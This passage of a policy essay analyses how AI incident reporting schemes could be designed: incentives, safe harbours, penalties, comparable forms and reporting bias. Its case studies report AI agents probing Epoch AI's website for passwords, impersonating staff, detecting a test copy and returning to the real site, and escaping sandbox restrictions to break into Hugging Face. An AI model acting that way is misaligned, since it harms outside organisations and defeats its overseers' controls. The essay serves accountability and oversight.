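If both firms share, they spend a third less. But firm 1 does even better if only firm 2 shares, because firm 2 then gets no help, goes back to spending 10, and has more to share with firm 1. If firm 2 shares nothing, firm 1 spends 10 whether or not it shares, so even a trivial cost of sharing would deter it. Gordon and colleagues conclude that without further incentives, neither firm shares anything.

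If somebody can enforce sharing at no cost, both firms' total costs always fall, but their security doesn't always improve. In one numerical example, a firm that received help cut its own spending so far that its chance of a breach rose slightly, from 0.185 to 0.194 per cent. AI labs could make a similar mistake by testing less because they expect warnings from the pool.

The model's remedy is to charge each member for the losses that breaches cause the other members, minus a fixed subsidy, so that each member has reason to treat the others' losses as its own. The host would have to verify those losses and know how each member's spending affects its risk. No host of an AI pool could do this, particularly when the harm is a false tip to the police.

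Kolt and colleagues propose a more practical rule, under which only developers who contribute information receive it. If access to the pool is worth 6 to a lab and depends on its reports, b rises from 2 to 8. The lab then reports when d exceeds 0.05, as it would with the legal protection above. But a lab could keep its access by sending trivial reports. Excluding a lab also leaves its agents more dangerous to everyone else, so the host should send urgent warnings to non-contributors too.

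Another proposal is that developers pay a deposit when they join and get it back in instalments as they take part in good faith. Someone would have to judge whether they were acting in good faith, which is difficult if the scheme's host sees only what members choose to send.

### Late and minimal reports

A lab can also comply only partially and still count as having reported. It may wait until its investigation is complete, leave out the facts that interest other labs most, or let lawyers replace the description of the failure with a sentence that gives no grounds for a lawsuit and teaches other labs nothing.

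Wei and Heim give the example of American car makers. When the federal road safety agency's document requirements were unclear, manufacturers denied that defects existed, gave the agency misleading answers, and claimed that problems were unrelated to safety. One manufacturer later recalled vehicles for the same problems the agency had identified.

A company may also delay disclosure for a better reason, because announcing a weakness before repairing it may attract more attacks. HKU Business School's *Timely Cybersecurity Disclosure and Information Manipulation* describes the concern that firms might therefore manipulate information about an incident to put off disclosure. American securities rules give firms four business days to disclose an incident after they determine that it is material, so a firm can gain time by taking longer to decide.

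*Delay in Reporting Security Incidents in Critical Information Systems* (2026), a review of 14 academic sources, finds that late reporting remains systemic despite EU deadlines of 24 and 72 hours. One cause is the gap between the findings of a technical investigation and the information required on the legal form. A scheme can narrow this gap by accepting a rough first notice written by an engineer.

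### What happens when reporting is compulsory

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) describes how the US government moved from voluntary standards to mandatory reporting in parts of cybersecurity. A legal duty stops a company from openly declining to report, but the company can still conceal a breach or fail to notice it.

Laube and Böhme model two identical firms that must report security breaches to an authority. A breach at one firm can spread to the other. The authority uses the reports to advise firms, which makes breaches less likely to spread. Each report costs the firm q in paperwork and lost reputation. With probability a, an auditor inspects a firm that has reported nothing, and finds any breach that occurred. The firm then bears the reporting cost anyway and pays a sanction S. It reports a breach it knows about when

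a ≥ q / (q + S)

This is the same decision rule, applied to the case where only an audit can lead to discovery and firms get no private benefit from reporting. If q is 0.2 and S is 1 (the direct cost of a breach), the authority has to audit with a probability of about 0.17. Without audits, firms report nothing if reporting costs them anything.

Raising the sanction would allow fewer audits. But an auditor cannot tell whether a firm hid a breach or never noticed it, so some sanctions fall on honest firms. The model assumes that firms miss 20 per cent of breaches, which the authors consider optimistic. With the figures above, a completely honest firm can expect to pay about 0.03 per breach in sanctions for breaches it missed.

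In this model, compulsory reporting with audits benefits society if breaches spread easily, reports cost little, the authority gives useful advice and firms detect most breaches. Otherwise, the regulator does better not to audit. In a journal version with the same title, Laube and Böhme (2016) still concluded that it may be difficult to set sanctions so that the law does more good than harm.

Some of these conditions fit AI labs better than others. Similar failures occur at several labs, so a good warning could prevent many of them. But Anthropic took months to notice some of its incidents, and if an auditor had found them first, the auditor would have had grounds to punish a lab that had hidden nothing. Investigators could often tell whether a lab had hidden an incident or missed it by checking whether anyone there had opened the alert or discussed the event. A scheme should reserve its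 heavy penalties for labs that knew about an incident and didn't report it.

### How NASA's reporting system works

American aviation tackles the cost of reporting directly. Wei and Heim describe NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) as the gold standard for voluntary reporting. It has received more than two million reports since 1975 from pilots, controllers and others who work in aviation. A report from a pilot goes through the following steps:

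1. The pilot sends the report to NASA, not to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates pilots and airlines. NASA runs the system but has no power to punish anyone.
2. NASA's analysts may call the pilot with questions. They then return a dated strip of the form that carries the pilot's name, and remove names and other identifying details from the record.
3. The FAA may not use the report to take action against the pilot. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes.
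4. The FAA may still learn of the violation from another source, such as a controller. It can then record a violation, but it waives the fine or licence suspension if the pilot can show that he or she reported within ten days. The violation must have been inadvertent, must not have involved a crime or an accident or shown that the pilot was unfit to fly, and must be the pilot's first on record in five years.
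5. Analysts look for hazards, alert the organisations that can fix them, and publish what they learn in a newsletter and a database.

The returned strip is clever because it gives the pilot a private benefit as soon as NASA has the report. It protects the pilot if the mistake is discovered, so it is most valuable when a controller may have seen the mistake. Under the exceptions, it does not cover pilots who break rules deliberately or repeatedly.

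Trust and usefulness also matter. The FAA involved the industry early in the design, and pilots can see what happens to their reports. American railways have a similar system, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies had joined by 2022. Some withdrew because they thought it was ineffective, so an independent host and a promise of confidentiality weren't enough to keep them.

### From pilots to AI companies

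The independence of NASA's aviation reporting scheme should be the easiest feature to carry over to AI labs. NASA cannot fine airlines and does not compete with them. Labs would probably speak more freely to a host that cannot fine them. The host should also not compete with them, which is hard to arrange if an industry alliance runs the scheme.

A regulator's promise of immunity protects a company less than it protects a pilot. A pilot may fear losing their licence most, and the FAA can promise not to take it. A lab also fears lawsuits, lost customers and investigations in several countries. If one regulator accounts for only 3 of the lab's reporting cost of 10, that regulator's promise lowers C to 7, and d must still exceed 0.125 for the lab to report.

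Anonymity is also much weaker in a small pool. A report that an unnamed pilot descended too early could have come from any of thousands of people. In a pool of six labs, a random guess is right one time in six, and if one lab runs 60 per cent of all agents, a reader who guesses that lab may be right more often than not. Readers may also be able to identify a developer from the tests it describes, as Kolt and colleagues point out.

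The host could remove the model's size, the type of test and the victim's industry from a report, but other labs may need those details to judge whether their own agents are at risk. It could instead wait until it has several similar cases and describe what they have in common. This works for patterns that develop slowly but not for urgent warnings. For those, members probably have to accept that others will guess who they are, and rely on rules about how recipients may use the information.

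A lab's engineer also normally needs a manager's and a lawyer's approval to file a report, whereas a pilot can write one alone on the evening of the incident. A scheme could let engineers report directly, as aviation workers do. The FAA runs another voluntary programme with labour unions, but Wei and Heim observe that AI companies have virtually none, so a lab's engineers would have less protection from their employer.

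### Safe harbours

A safe harbour for AI labs could bar regulators from using a report as evidence, reduce penalties for labs that report, or both. GovAI recommends piloting such arrangements to encourage candid, early reports. Kolt and colleagues suggest copying those in environmental and financial regulation.

The objection to a safe harbour is that it could protect a negligent lab. Suppose a lab ignores three warnings about a test environment, its agents break into a hospital's computer systems, and it files an excellent report the next day. If filing the report let the lab escape all liability, it would have had less reason to fix the environment.

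NASA's system is a partial answer because it protects the report without hiding the facts. Regulators and victims could still prove negligence from the lab's logs and emails, and the lab would still have to compensate the hospital. Protection could also exclude deliberate violations and failures the lab already knew about and hadn't fixed. Aviation's condition of five years without a violation would need changing, since a company that runs millions of tests may never meet it. Withdrawing protection when the same safeguard fails again for the same reason would make more sense.

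Labs should also have only a short time to claim the protection. If a lab could still claim it after a journalist had asked about the incident, it would lose nothing by waiting to report. The White House task force's reported idea of 12 months of limited liability would be easier to defend if companies had to earn it for each incident by reporting promptly.

SAFE, the scheme that Nvidia's alliance has drafted, is modelled on NASA's system but has no formal safe harbour. According to Axios, the alliance expects companies to take part anyway, because cybersecurity already has a culture of sharing information about threats. Julien Soriano of Nvidia said of potential members, "They want to share." The Linux Foundation says SAFE would focus on learning rather than blame and respect members' existing legal obligations.

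That reply is only partly convincing. Threat reports usually describe what a criminal did, while many SAFE reports would describe what the member's own product did. Security companies haven't always shared freely either. Gordon and colleagues cite a 2002 survey in which about 48 per cent of respondents said their company told nobody after a security incident, and fewer than 10 per cent said it told an industry sharing centre. Habits may well have improved since then. Still, the draft offers little besides trust to reassure a member's legal department, even though it states that "trust is not a security control".

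A private body such as SAFE cannot grant immunity from courts or regulators, but it could have its members sign a contract not to use one another's reports in lawsuits or advertising. That would remove the part of the risk of reporting that comes from other members.

### Confidentiality

Confidential reporting limits the damage to a lab's reputation and helps protect its trade secrets. But because the public doesn't see the reports, people might never learn which lab's agents cause the most trouble, and a lab could answer every awkward question by saying that it had already told the scheme's host.

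The most urgent problem with confidential reporting is that it doesn't alert the victim. If OpenAI had confidentially reported the Medicare breach to an industry pool on the day it discovered it, the Australian government would still not have known. Confidentiality should therefore cover the analysis a lab gives the scheme's host, but never excuse the lab from telling the organisation its agent entered.

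Giving different readers different versions of a report would also help. Kolt and colleagues would let trusted government bodies see which developer filed a report, while other developers and independent experts could receive some reports without the name. The public could get a delayed account of each serious incident. This would do little to reassure a lab that fears governments more than rivals. A court could also order a host without legal backing to hand over its files.

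Wei and Heim note that few systems serve both learning and accountability, because the two goals often require opposite designs. Aviation uses separate channels. Airlines must report certain accidents to the FAA, and ASRS handles confidential reports. A confidential AI pool would similarly work best alongside public reporting of severe harm.

### Penalties

Some evidence suggests that compulsory reporting changes behaviour. Wei and Heim cite a study of American data breach laws, which found that requiring companies to report breaches to state attorneys general reduced consumer complaints of identity theft by an average of 10.1 per cent, possibly because companies became more careful. The study also found that where states exempted breaches of encrypted data, companies used this loophole to avoid reporting breaches even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. Complaints about data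 breaches fell by 13.1 per cent in states that closed the loophole.

Penalties can also encourage the minimal reports described above. Suppose the earlier lab, with C = 10, b = 2 and L = 40, can file a minimal report instead. This costs 3, brings no benefit, and cuts the loss on discovery from 40 to 10, because the lab can say that it did report. The lab chooses the option with the lowest expected cost.

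| Rules | Lab stays silent if d is | Lab files a thin report if d is | Lab files a full report if d is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | Below 0.1 | 0.1 to 0.5 | Above 0.5 |
| Loss for silence doubled to 80 | Below 0.04 | 0.04 to 0.5 | Above 0.5 |
| Loss after a thin report raised to 30 | Below 0.2 | Never | Above 0.2 |
| Full reports protected, so C falls to 4 | Below 0.05 | Never | Above 0.05 |

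Doubling the penalty for silence produces more reports, but all the extra ones are thin. Penalising thin reports gets rid of them, but a lab that faces a d of 0.15 then files no report. Protection works best in this example, as long as it covers only full reports. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why a regulator shouldn't judge a penalty by how many reports it produces.

A scheme also has to distinguish reports that withhold details from reports filed before the details were known. The fair test is whether the lab left out something it knew when it filed, or failed to add what it learned later.

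### Whistleblower channels

A channel for employees to report incidents their lab would rather keep quiet raises d, the chance of discovery. If the lab's managers put d at 0.1, they stay silent, but if they raise their estimate to 0.25 because an employee might come forward, reporting becomes the better choice. Audits also raise d.

Extra reporters are useful even when the main ones do their job. Wei and Heim cite a study of wildlife strikes on aircraft in which air traffic staff supplied 7 per cent of the reports in the FAA's database and added information to another 7 per cent from other sources.

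Employees face a version of the lab's problem, since they bear the burden of reporting and others benefit. They may fear being identified even in an anonymous system, because a manager can probably guess who reported an incident that only five people knew about. California's SB 53 protects certain safety staff from retaliation and requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel. But the protection mainly covers reports of catastrophic dangers and violations of the act, so it may not help an engineer who reports a failed login to an industry pool.

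Companies might also react by letting fewer people see the logs, so fewer people would notice incidents. An employee may misunderstand an event, and if the report is anonymous, investigators can't ask them about it. A host could reduce these problems by keeping the employee's identity confidential instead of accepting only anonymous reports, and by treating the report as a reason to question the lab, not as proof.

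### Competition-law clearance

Competition law limits what rivals may tell one another about matters such as prices, output and launch plans. An incident report can accidentally reveal this kind of information, for example that a lab has a new model in testing or that a safety problem will delay its release.

Antitrust authorities can reassure companies in advance. In 2014, the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission said that well-designed exchanges of cyber threat information were unlikely to raise competition concerns. Companies can also ask the Justice Department whether it currently intends to challenge a planned exchange. An AI scheme could seek similar reassurance. The Frontier Model Forum has already designed its exchange with antitrust law in mind.

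Clearance might protect collusion. Labs may reasonably tell one another that agents can escape through a particular network setting. But if they also agreed that none would release a new agent before the spring, or that a costly safeguard was unnecessary, customers and the public could lose out, even if everyone was sincerely discussing safety. The clearance should therefore cover only the exchange of technical facts, and joint business decisions should require separate approval.

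Kolt and colleagues propose that reports to other developers describe the hazardous behaviour but leave out commercial details such as the model's architecture, training methods, computing power and data. A standard form would make this easier because lawyers could approve its fields once instead of arguing over every report.

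## Why reports from different labs do not match

A standard form would save lawyers time but would not by itself make reports comparable. Even when two labs each notice an incident, report it and describe it candidly, the host may be unable to compare the two records. The labs may use forms that ask for different facts, interpret the same field differently, rate severity on different scales or count in different units. If a lab changes its account between the first report and the last, the record also depends on which version the host reads.

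### Different forms

Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, compared the AI Incident Database with another public collection, the AIAAIC Repository, as of May 2024. Together the two had 19 different fields but shared only six: the incident's number, title, description and date, and the system's developer and deployer. Only AIAAIC had fields for country and sector, and only the AI Incident Database had one for the people harmed. Someone who merged the two could count incidents by developer but couldn't say which groups were harmed most often. Neither database had enough detail to analyse causes properly.

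Labs that build their own internal forms will run into the same problem unless they start from a common model. The existing candidates are the European Commission's template for serious incidents, the OECD's common framework with 29 criteria, and a set of standard components proposed by Dixon and Frase of CSET. Sidhu and colleagues list these components as the type of incident, the nature and severity of the harm, technical data, the people and organisations affected, and the surrounding context. The table compares the three candidates on four basic facts. Some entries come from the EU and OECD definitions of an incident, because these affect what a lab would write in the form.

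| | European Commission | OECD | CSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | Start, end and detection, without formal definitions | An incident can be a "series of events", so it may last for months | No separate component, so dates would probably go under context |
| System identity | "An AI system" | "One or more AI systems" | Part of technical data |
| Cause | An incident or malfunction | Development, use or malfunction | Technical data and context |
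| Impact | Four outcomes, most of which must be serious | Similar harms, with no test of seriousness | Nature and severity of the harm, with near misses included |

Small differences in wording can change how many reports a lab files. If agents running on two different models attack a company together, a lab could cover the attack in one OECD report, but under the EU's wording it might reasonably file one report for each system. CSET's headings are broad enough to fit almost any incident, but labs have to decide what to put under them. One lab might enter a model's name as "technical data" while another attaches the full log.

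### Trajectory Labs and Epoch AI

An episode from October 2026 shows how much a report can depend on who writes it. Trajectory Labs, a research company, tested whether agents would break rules when given an impossible task. It asked them for the official answers to problems that did not exist in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark run by the research organisation Epoch AI, and repeatedly told them never to give up.

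On 20 October, according to TecnoAndroid's *Gemini*, about 40 agents began searching Epoch's real website for administrators' passwords and the benchmark's private logs. Epoch noticed and set up a hotline where the agents could write to its staff. In three hours, the agents sent 36,411 requests to a decoy address and 487 messages to the hotline, some in the names of real Epoch employees. Trajectory Labs found out by rereading the agents' transcripts and told Epoch the next morning.

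The two organisations then moved the tests to a local copy of the website. On 23 October, some agents worked out that it was a copy, found the real site's address and went back to the real site. From 26 October, Epoch agreed to take part in more experiments, knowing that the agents would have internet access. The agents sent it more than 65,000 further requests.

Epoch AI and Trajectory Labs both published accounts. The summary of Epoch's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in which agents probed the site and impersonated staff, and says the agents accessed no private data. It names Trajectory Labs but not the model. Epoch had not independently verified which models took part, so Trajectory Labs is the only source identifying Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Trajectory Labs had the transcripts and knew the agents' instructions, and it acknowledged failings in its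 own procedures.

Each organisation could best describe what happened on its own side. Trajectory Labs knew why the agents had been trying so hard, but it could hardly confirm from transcripts alone that the agents had not reached anything private on Epoch's servers. Google could have written a third report about the model's safeguards. Punto Informatico's *Agenti Gemini 4 Argon possono aggirare le restrizioni* reports that Google knew of the tests, but that it was unclear whether the company had improved its protections.

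Punto Informatico reports 80 agents, while TecnoAndroid reports 40. Both could be right if 40 agents took part on the first day and 40 more joined later, though neither outlet explains its number. A form that asked for "number of agents" without specifying a period could get either answer.

### One field, several defensible answers

Suppose Epoch and Trajectory Labs had both filled in a form with an "end date" field. Epoch might enter 23 October, the date of the last reported intrusion before it agreed to further tests. Trajectory Labs might enter 2 November, when, according to GeekWeek's *Niewinny asystent?*, it suspended all its safety tests. The incident lasted 3 days if it ended with the unauthorised activity, but 13 if it ended with the work that had caused that activity.

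Start dates can differ as well. OpenAI's timeline puts the break-in at Hugging Face on 11 to 13 July. SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, an analysis by a security vendor, reports that Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the attackers' actions from 9 to 13 July. The earlier start may reflect steps the agents took before they reached the production systems. Readers could also confuse the dates an investigation covers with the dates of the incident. Wijk and colleagues list 26 June to 13 July as in scope for their investigation, while Redwood Research adds that they focused mostly on 7 to 13 July.

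The field for the system's identity can also be hard to fill in, because several organisations may have a part in one agent. One builds the model, another connects it to tools, a third runs it, and a fourth may rent out the servers. The AI Incident Database has a record of a coding agent based on Gemini 3.5 that reportedly caused a 33-minute outage. The record lists Google DeepMind, "AI agent system developers" and "Large language model developers" as alleged developers. A search for Google would find this record, but a count by developer would list one agent under three developers, two of which are not organisations.

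Outsiders sometimes cannot identify the model involved in an incident. TechRadar's *Thanks again for your help!* reports that investigators recorded more than 2,600 attempts by agents to get information from Amap, a Chinese mapping service, in September and October 2026. The investigators traced the agents to Tencent's cloud servers but could not establish which models they ran on. Tencent attributed the activity to tests of outside models. An incident report that listed "Tencent" as the system would therefore identify the owner of the servers, not the model.

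A lab reporting the Hugging Face breach could enter at least three different causes: "faulty test", "training" or "software vulnerability". Qubit's *A bíró, aki ott sem volt* (2026) reports that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks in OpenAI's test were faulty, for instance because a necessary file was missing, and that training had taught the models never to stop trying. SC Media adds that the agents reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in the software that was supposed to restrict their access. A form that allowed only one answer would lose the other two. The three groups of causes that Ezell and colleagues distinguish would be more useful as a checklist on which labs could tick more than one.

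### Severity scales that disagree on the order

The October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA advises labs to agree on severity scores in advance. If each lab sets its scores on its own, the shared pool will contain scores that look alike but mean different things.

Suppose Lab A rates incidents from 1 to 5 by the harm they caused, and Lab B by how far the agent escaped control. Lab A would give a 1 to the failed attempt to get malicious code into an open-source project during tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), while Lab B would give it a 4. If an agent misread a request and deleted a customer's files, Lab A would rate the incident 3 and Lab B would rate it 1. No conversion table can translate one scale into the other, because the labs rank the two incidents in opposite orders.

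Organizations outside the labs also use their own scales. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, rates incidents by loss of control. IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) puts three incidents from the summer of 2026 at Level 2 of this scale. One of them, the AISI case, would have ranked near the bottom of a scale based on harm.

A shared form could ask for separate ratings of the harm that occurred, the harm that could have occurred, and the limits the agent broke. Labs would still disagree about the harm that could have occurred, since rating it requires a guess, but that disagreement would no longer affect the other two ratings.

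### Seven hundred agents and one target

The number of incidents in the attack on Hugging Face depends on what counts as an AI system. If each agent is a system, there were 688 incidents, based on Qubit's count of the agents that took part. If each model is a system, there was one incident per model, which means at least two, since SC Media describes the attacker as "an autonomous AI agent, driven by a combination of OpenAI models". If the whole test is the system, there was one incident.

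Comparing companies makes the problem worse. Anthropic disclosed three incidents in the same month, one per organisation, involving six test runs. The table ranks the two companies using three different units. It treats one of Anthropic's test runs as equivalent to one of OpenAI's agents, although the two are only roughly equivalent.

| Unit of counting | OpenAI | Anthropic | Company with more incidents |
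|---|---|---|---|
| Failure in a test set-up | 1 | 1 | Neither |
| Organisation entered | 1 | 3 | Anthropic |
| Agent or test run | 688 | 6 | OpenAI |

The first row assumes that Anthropic's three cases came from the same faulty test environment. The second row leaves out a third party's code-testing system, which OpenAI's agents also took control of on their way to Hugging Face, according to SC Media. If that system's owner counts as another organisation entered, OpenAI's total rises to two. The counts can differ in these ways even if neither company misreports anything.

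The incidents in AISI's tests could be attributed to the models' developers or to AISI, which ran the agents. AISI ran 122 tests on seven models in late July, according to Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test*. In 10 of them, agents acted against real targets on the internet. AISI identified 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, though AISI's *Incident Report* refers to a single incident. Anthropic looks far worse than OpenAI if the host counts actions, but the two are equal if it counts one incident per model. A ranking of operators would attribute everything to AISI.

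Even "action" can have different meanings. Hugging Face's 17,600 actions were individual steps recovered from logs. One of AISI's 19 actions could presumably include dozens of these steps, such as opening a false account, writing to a maintainer and submitting code. Comparing the two totals directly would make the Hugging Face attack look more than 900 times as large. The number of tests is also easy to misread. Business Standard describes one evaluation that AISI ran 122 times, while AISI's technical paper, which Willison (2026) quotes, refers to 122 attempts on two challenges.

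The most practical solution is one record for each connected episode, with separate fields for the numbers of organisations, models, agents and actions. Analysts could then count in whichever unit suited their question. A scheme would still need a rule for where an episode ends. For example, actions could belong to one episode if they came from the same failed safeguard and happened before the operator learned of the failure.

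Under this rule, the Hugging Face attack counts as one incident, and so do the 20 visa applications by Anthropic's model. The intrusions at Epoch on 20 and 23 October count as two, because Trajectory Labs knew about the first before the second began. The rule makes a lab look better if it is slow to detect problems. If Anthropic had discovered the first visa application the same day and failed to prevent the next 19, it might have had to report several incidents. A host that used this rule should publish the number of actions and the time to detection next to the number of incidents.

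### Accounts that change

On 30 July, Anthropic described its three break-ins as closer to operational failure than to misalignment, meaning it mostly blamed the test set-up and not the model's aims. By the end of August, according to MINT Lab's *Agents and AI Security* (2026), it had changed its diagnosis and attributed these cases and the one at AISI to a failure of operational security and two problems with the model: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to cause harm while pursuing a narrow task. Investigations were continuing, and METR planned an independent review, so the diagnosis could change again.

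A host that recorded causes from the July report would have put all three cases under "test set-up". Using the later account, it would have put them under both "test set-up" and "model behaviour". The share of the pool's incidents recorded as involving model behaviour would have risen even though no model had done anything new.

Some of the disagreement was about interpretation. MINT Lab notes that Tim Hua challenged Anthropic's first explanation on the forum LessWrong the day it appeared. In the evaluation, the model was told that it had no internet access when it did, and a fictional target had the same name as a real website. Reasonable people who knew all this could still disagree about whether the model or the test was mainly at fault.

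Outsiders may also find new facts after a lab considers a case closed. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, September 2026) presents evidence that agents had been using a web security service to get around restrictions since at least 6 March, two months or more before the incidents already known to the public. It links some of the activity to groups of agents that others had attributed to OpenAI. A host would have to decide whether to change the start date of an existing record or open a new one, and two hosts might decide differently.

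### How often people classify an incident alike

People can disagree about how to apply the categories that are supposed to reduce this kind of disagreement. Sidhu and colleagues separate taxonomies that sort incidents by cause from those that sort them by harm. A causal taxonomy from the MIT AI Risk Repository classifies events by whether a human or an AI caused them, whether they were intentional, and when they happened. Intent is already difficult to classify for the Hugging Face breach, since the agents deliberately attacked a company that nobody at OpenAI intended them to attack.

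The AI Incident Database hosts several taxonomies because its founders expected reasonable people to classify the same incident differently. Nobody has applied any of them to the whole database. Sidhu and colleagues accept having several, since people use a taxonomy of causes and a taxonomy of harms to answer different questions. But two people who use the same taxonomy should usually classify an incident the same way.

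A common measure of whether they do is Cohen's kappa. It compares the share of cases on which two people agree with the share on which they would agree by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. In the following invented example, two coders sort 100 reports into "serious" and "not serious".

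| | Coder B: serious | Coder B: not serious |
|---|---|---|
| Coder A: serious | 4 | 6 |
| Coder A: not serious | 6 | 84 |

The coders agree on 88 of the 100 reports, but each calls only 10 reports serious, so they would agree on about 82 even if they assigned those labels at random (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82). Kappa is therefore (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.33, which is poor. Of the 16 reports that at least one coder considers serious, they agree on only four.

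Kappa can also be negative, which means that two labs agreed less often than expected by chance. Lab A and Lab B, which interpreted "significant" differently, made the same reporting decision on two of the six events. Each reported half of the events, so chance agreement was 0.5, and kappa is (0.33 − 0.5) / 0.5, or about −0.33.

There is little direct evidence about AI incidents. Agarwal and Nene warn that people classify incidents and harms differently depending on their experience and understanding, but they inferred this from examining incident databases and did not give the same cases to several coders. They found that three of six AIAAIC entries from 2024 might not be AI incidents, depending on the definition. One was about journals that had published papers with AI-written introductions. Six entries are too few for an estimate, but they suggest that people can disagree about whether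 something is an AI incident before they choose a category for it.

In a larger example from American hospitals, 62 per cent of the events that reviewers had judged harmful were ones that staff did not consider reportable. This figure isn't a kappa, because it leaves out events that both groups would have dismissed, but it shows that trained people with access to the same notes can disagree about most of the cases that matter.

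A scheme could measure with little effort how far its members agree by asking each of them to classify the same 50 invented incidents once a year. It could also ask AI models to classify them, since models will probably do some of this work. However, two copies of one model may agree because they make the same mistakes, so the host should compare models with people as well as with one another.

### Remedies and what they cost

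Most of these mismatches have known remedies. The easiest is a short list of fields that every member must complete. It could replace "start" and "end" with the dates of the first and last unauthorised actions, the day the lab noticed and the day it fixed the weakness. It could also ask separately for the model, its developer and the organisation running it. But a short list suits familiar incidents best. In early 2026, few people would have thought to ask whether agents had communicated with one another, and that communication turned out to be central to the Hugging Face breach.

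Written coding rules with worked examples would help members complete the fields in the same way. Members can disagree about what "Count connected actions as one incident" means, but a ruling that the 20 visa applications count as one incident with 20 actions leaves much less room for argument. Someone has to write these rulings and keep them consistent, and members will lobby for rulings that make their numbers look better. After a few years, the rulebook may be so long that only specialists read it.

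Members also need a way to show how sure they are. If a form has no place to record doubt, a lab may guess or leave the field blank, and a blank could mean "none", "unknown" or "we forgot". Markers for "known", "estimated" and "unknown" would remove this ambiguity, and several groups already use something similar. One taxonomy in the AI Incident Database labels each entry "known" or "potential". Cable and colleagues divide their timeline into evidence of higher and moderate confidence, and Transluce, where several of them work, marks one case in its *Incident Investigations* "Model and operator unknown". A lab that would rather not investigate could answer "unknown" for convenience, so the host could require a date by which the lab will try to find out.

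Staged reports, like those in SAFE's draft, allow for facts that change. The host has to keep every version and state which one it used for each statistic, or it will mix early guesses from some labs with finished investigations from others. It also has to follow up with members that don't send the later reports. A simple safeguard is to compare incidents only at the same stage, such as after 90 days, although this makes the statistics at least three months old.

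Another remedy is for the host's staff to classify every report, whatever category the member chose. This removes differences in how labs classify incidents and would have put Lab A's and Lab B's incidents on the same scale. If two people each spent 20 minutes per report on 300 reports a year, the work would take only 200 hours, plus time to settle disagreements. But the staff can only work with what the lab wrote, and if they misunderstand a category, they will misapply it to every member's reports. Labs should be able to see and challenge the classification, which will take more time.

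Reports can be recoded later only if they include a written description alongside the categories. A description can record that an agent believed a real website was part of a test, even if no category covers this. Free text takes longer to analyse, though. It is also more likely to reveal trade secrets or raise legal concerns, so members will probably write less of it than the host would like.

The descriptions are most valuable when the scheme changes its categories, which it will have to do. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a taxonomy based on technology from before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other". But each revision makes it harder to compare one year with the next. A host can reduce this problem by rereading the old reports, or by classifying new reports under both the old and new categories for a year, which takes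 roughly twice the work.

Rereading old reports works only if they contain enough detail. Suppose a scheme received 60 reports of "security breaches" last year and now adds a category for agents that break into outside systems. Its staff find that 20 of the old reports clearly belong in the new category, 25 clearly do not, and 15 are too brief to tell. The number of such break-ins reported last year was therefore between 20 and 35. If members report 30 this year, the staff can't tell whether the number rose or fell.

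## How missing and mismatched reports distort the picture of risk

Suppose a host settles every question of classification and knows exactly how many reports of each kind it received this year. The counts still don't show how often the members' agents go wrong. On average, the number of reports from a lab is the product of three quantities:

expected reports = exposure × incident rate × reporting probability

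Exposure is the amount of activity in which incidents could happen, such as agent-hours or test runs. The incident rate is the number of incidents per unit of exposure. The reporting probability is the chance that an incident is reported to the pool, which requires staff to notice it, judge it reportable and file a report.

If a lab runs 1 million agent-hours, has 50 incidents per million hours and reports 40 per cent of them, the host can expect 20 reports. It can also expect 20 from a lab that runs 2 million hours, has 12.5 incidents per million and reports 80 per cent, even though the first lab's incident rate is four times as high. To work out a lab's incident rate from its reports, the host needs to know how many hours its agents ran and what share of its incidents it reported, and the host usually knows neither.

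### When the safer lab looks worse

Two hypothetical labs have equal exposure. Lab A has 40 incidents and reports 80 per cent of them, or 32. Lab B has 100 incidents and reports 20 per cent, or 20. A customer who compares the number of reports will think Lab B is safer, although it had two and a half times as many incidents. Lab A could also look safer than Lab B without fixing anything, by reporting only 19 of its 40 incidents.

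Something similar happened in American nursing homes, which must report falls that cause major injuries. A government website, Care Compare, publishes each home's rate to help families choose. In *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury* (2025), the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) searched a year of hospital billing records for residents admitted after such falls, then checked whether the homes had reported the falls. They had left out 18,369 of 42,236.

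Nursing homes with the lowest published fall rates (0 to 2 per cent of long-stay residents) failed to report almost two-thirds of their falls, while those with the highest rates (5 per cent or more) failed to report about one-third. One large home in New York reported 3 of its 13 falls. Its published rate was 1.3 per cent, against a national average of 3.4 per cent, and it had the top overall rating of five stars.

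HHS OIG concludes that the low published rates are probably explained by unreported falls, not better care. Unreported falls may explain only part of the difference between homes. Suppose a home with a published rate of 1.5 per cent reported a third of its falls, and a home with a published rate of 6 per cent reported two-thirds. Their true rates would be about 4.5 and 9 per cent, so the gap would shrink from fourfold to twofold. This correction is rough, because the inspectors checked only falls that led to a hospital stay paid for by Medicare and did not try to recalculate the published rates.

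HHS OIG inspectors had found much the same thing among home health agencies, which failed to report 55 per cent of serious falls (*Home Health Agencies Failed to Report Over Half of Falls*, 2023).

### When falling risk looks like rising risk

The reporting probability can also change over time. Suppose a pool's members have 100 incidents one year and 75 the next, with the same exposure, while better monitoring raises the reporting probability from 0.2 to 0.4. The host receives 20 reports in the first year and 30 in the second. Reports have risen by half even though incidents have fallen by a quarter, and a newspaper could easily present the increase as evidence that AI is getting more dangerous.

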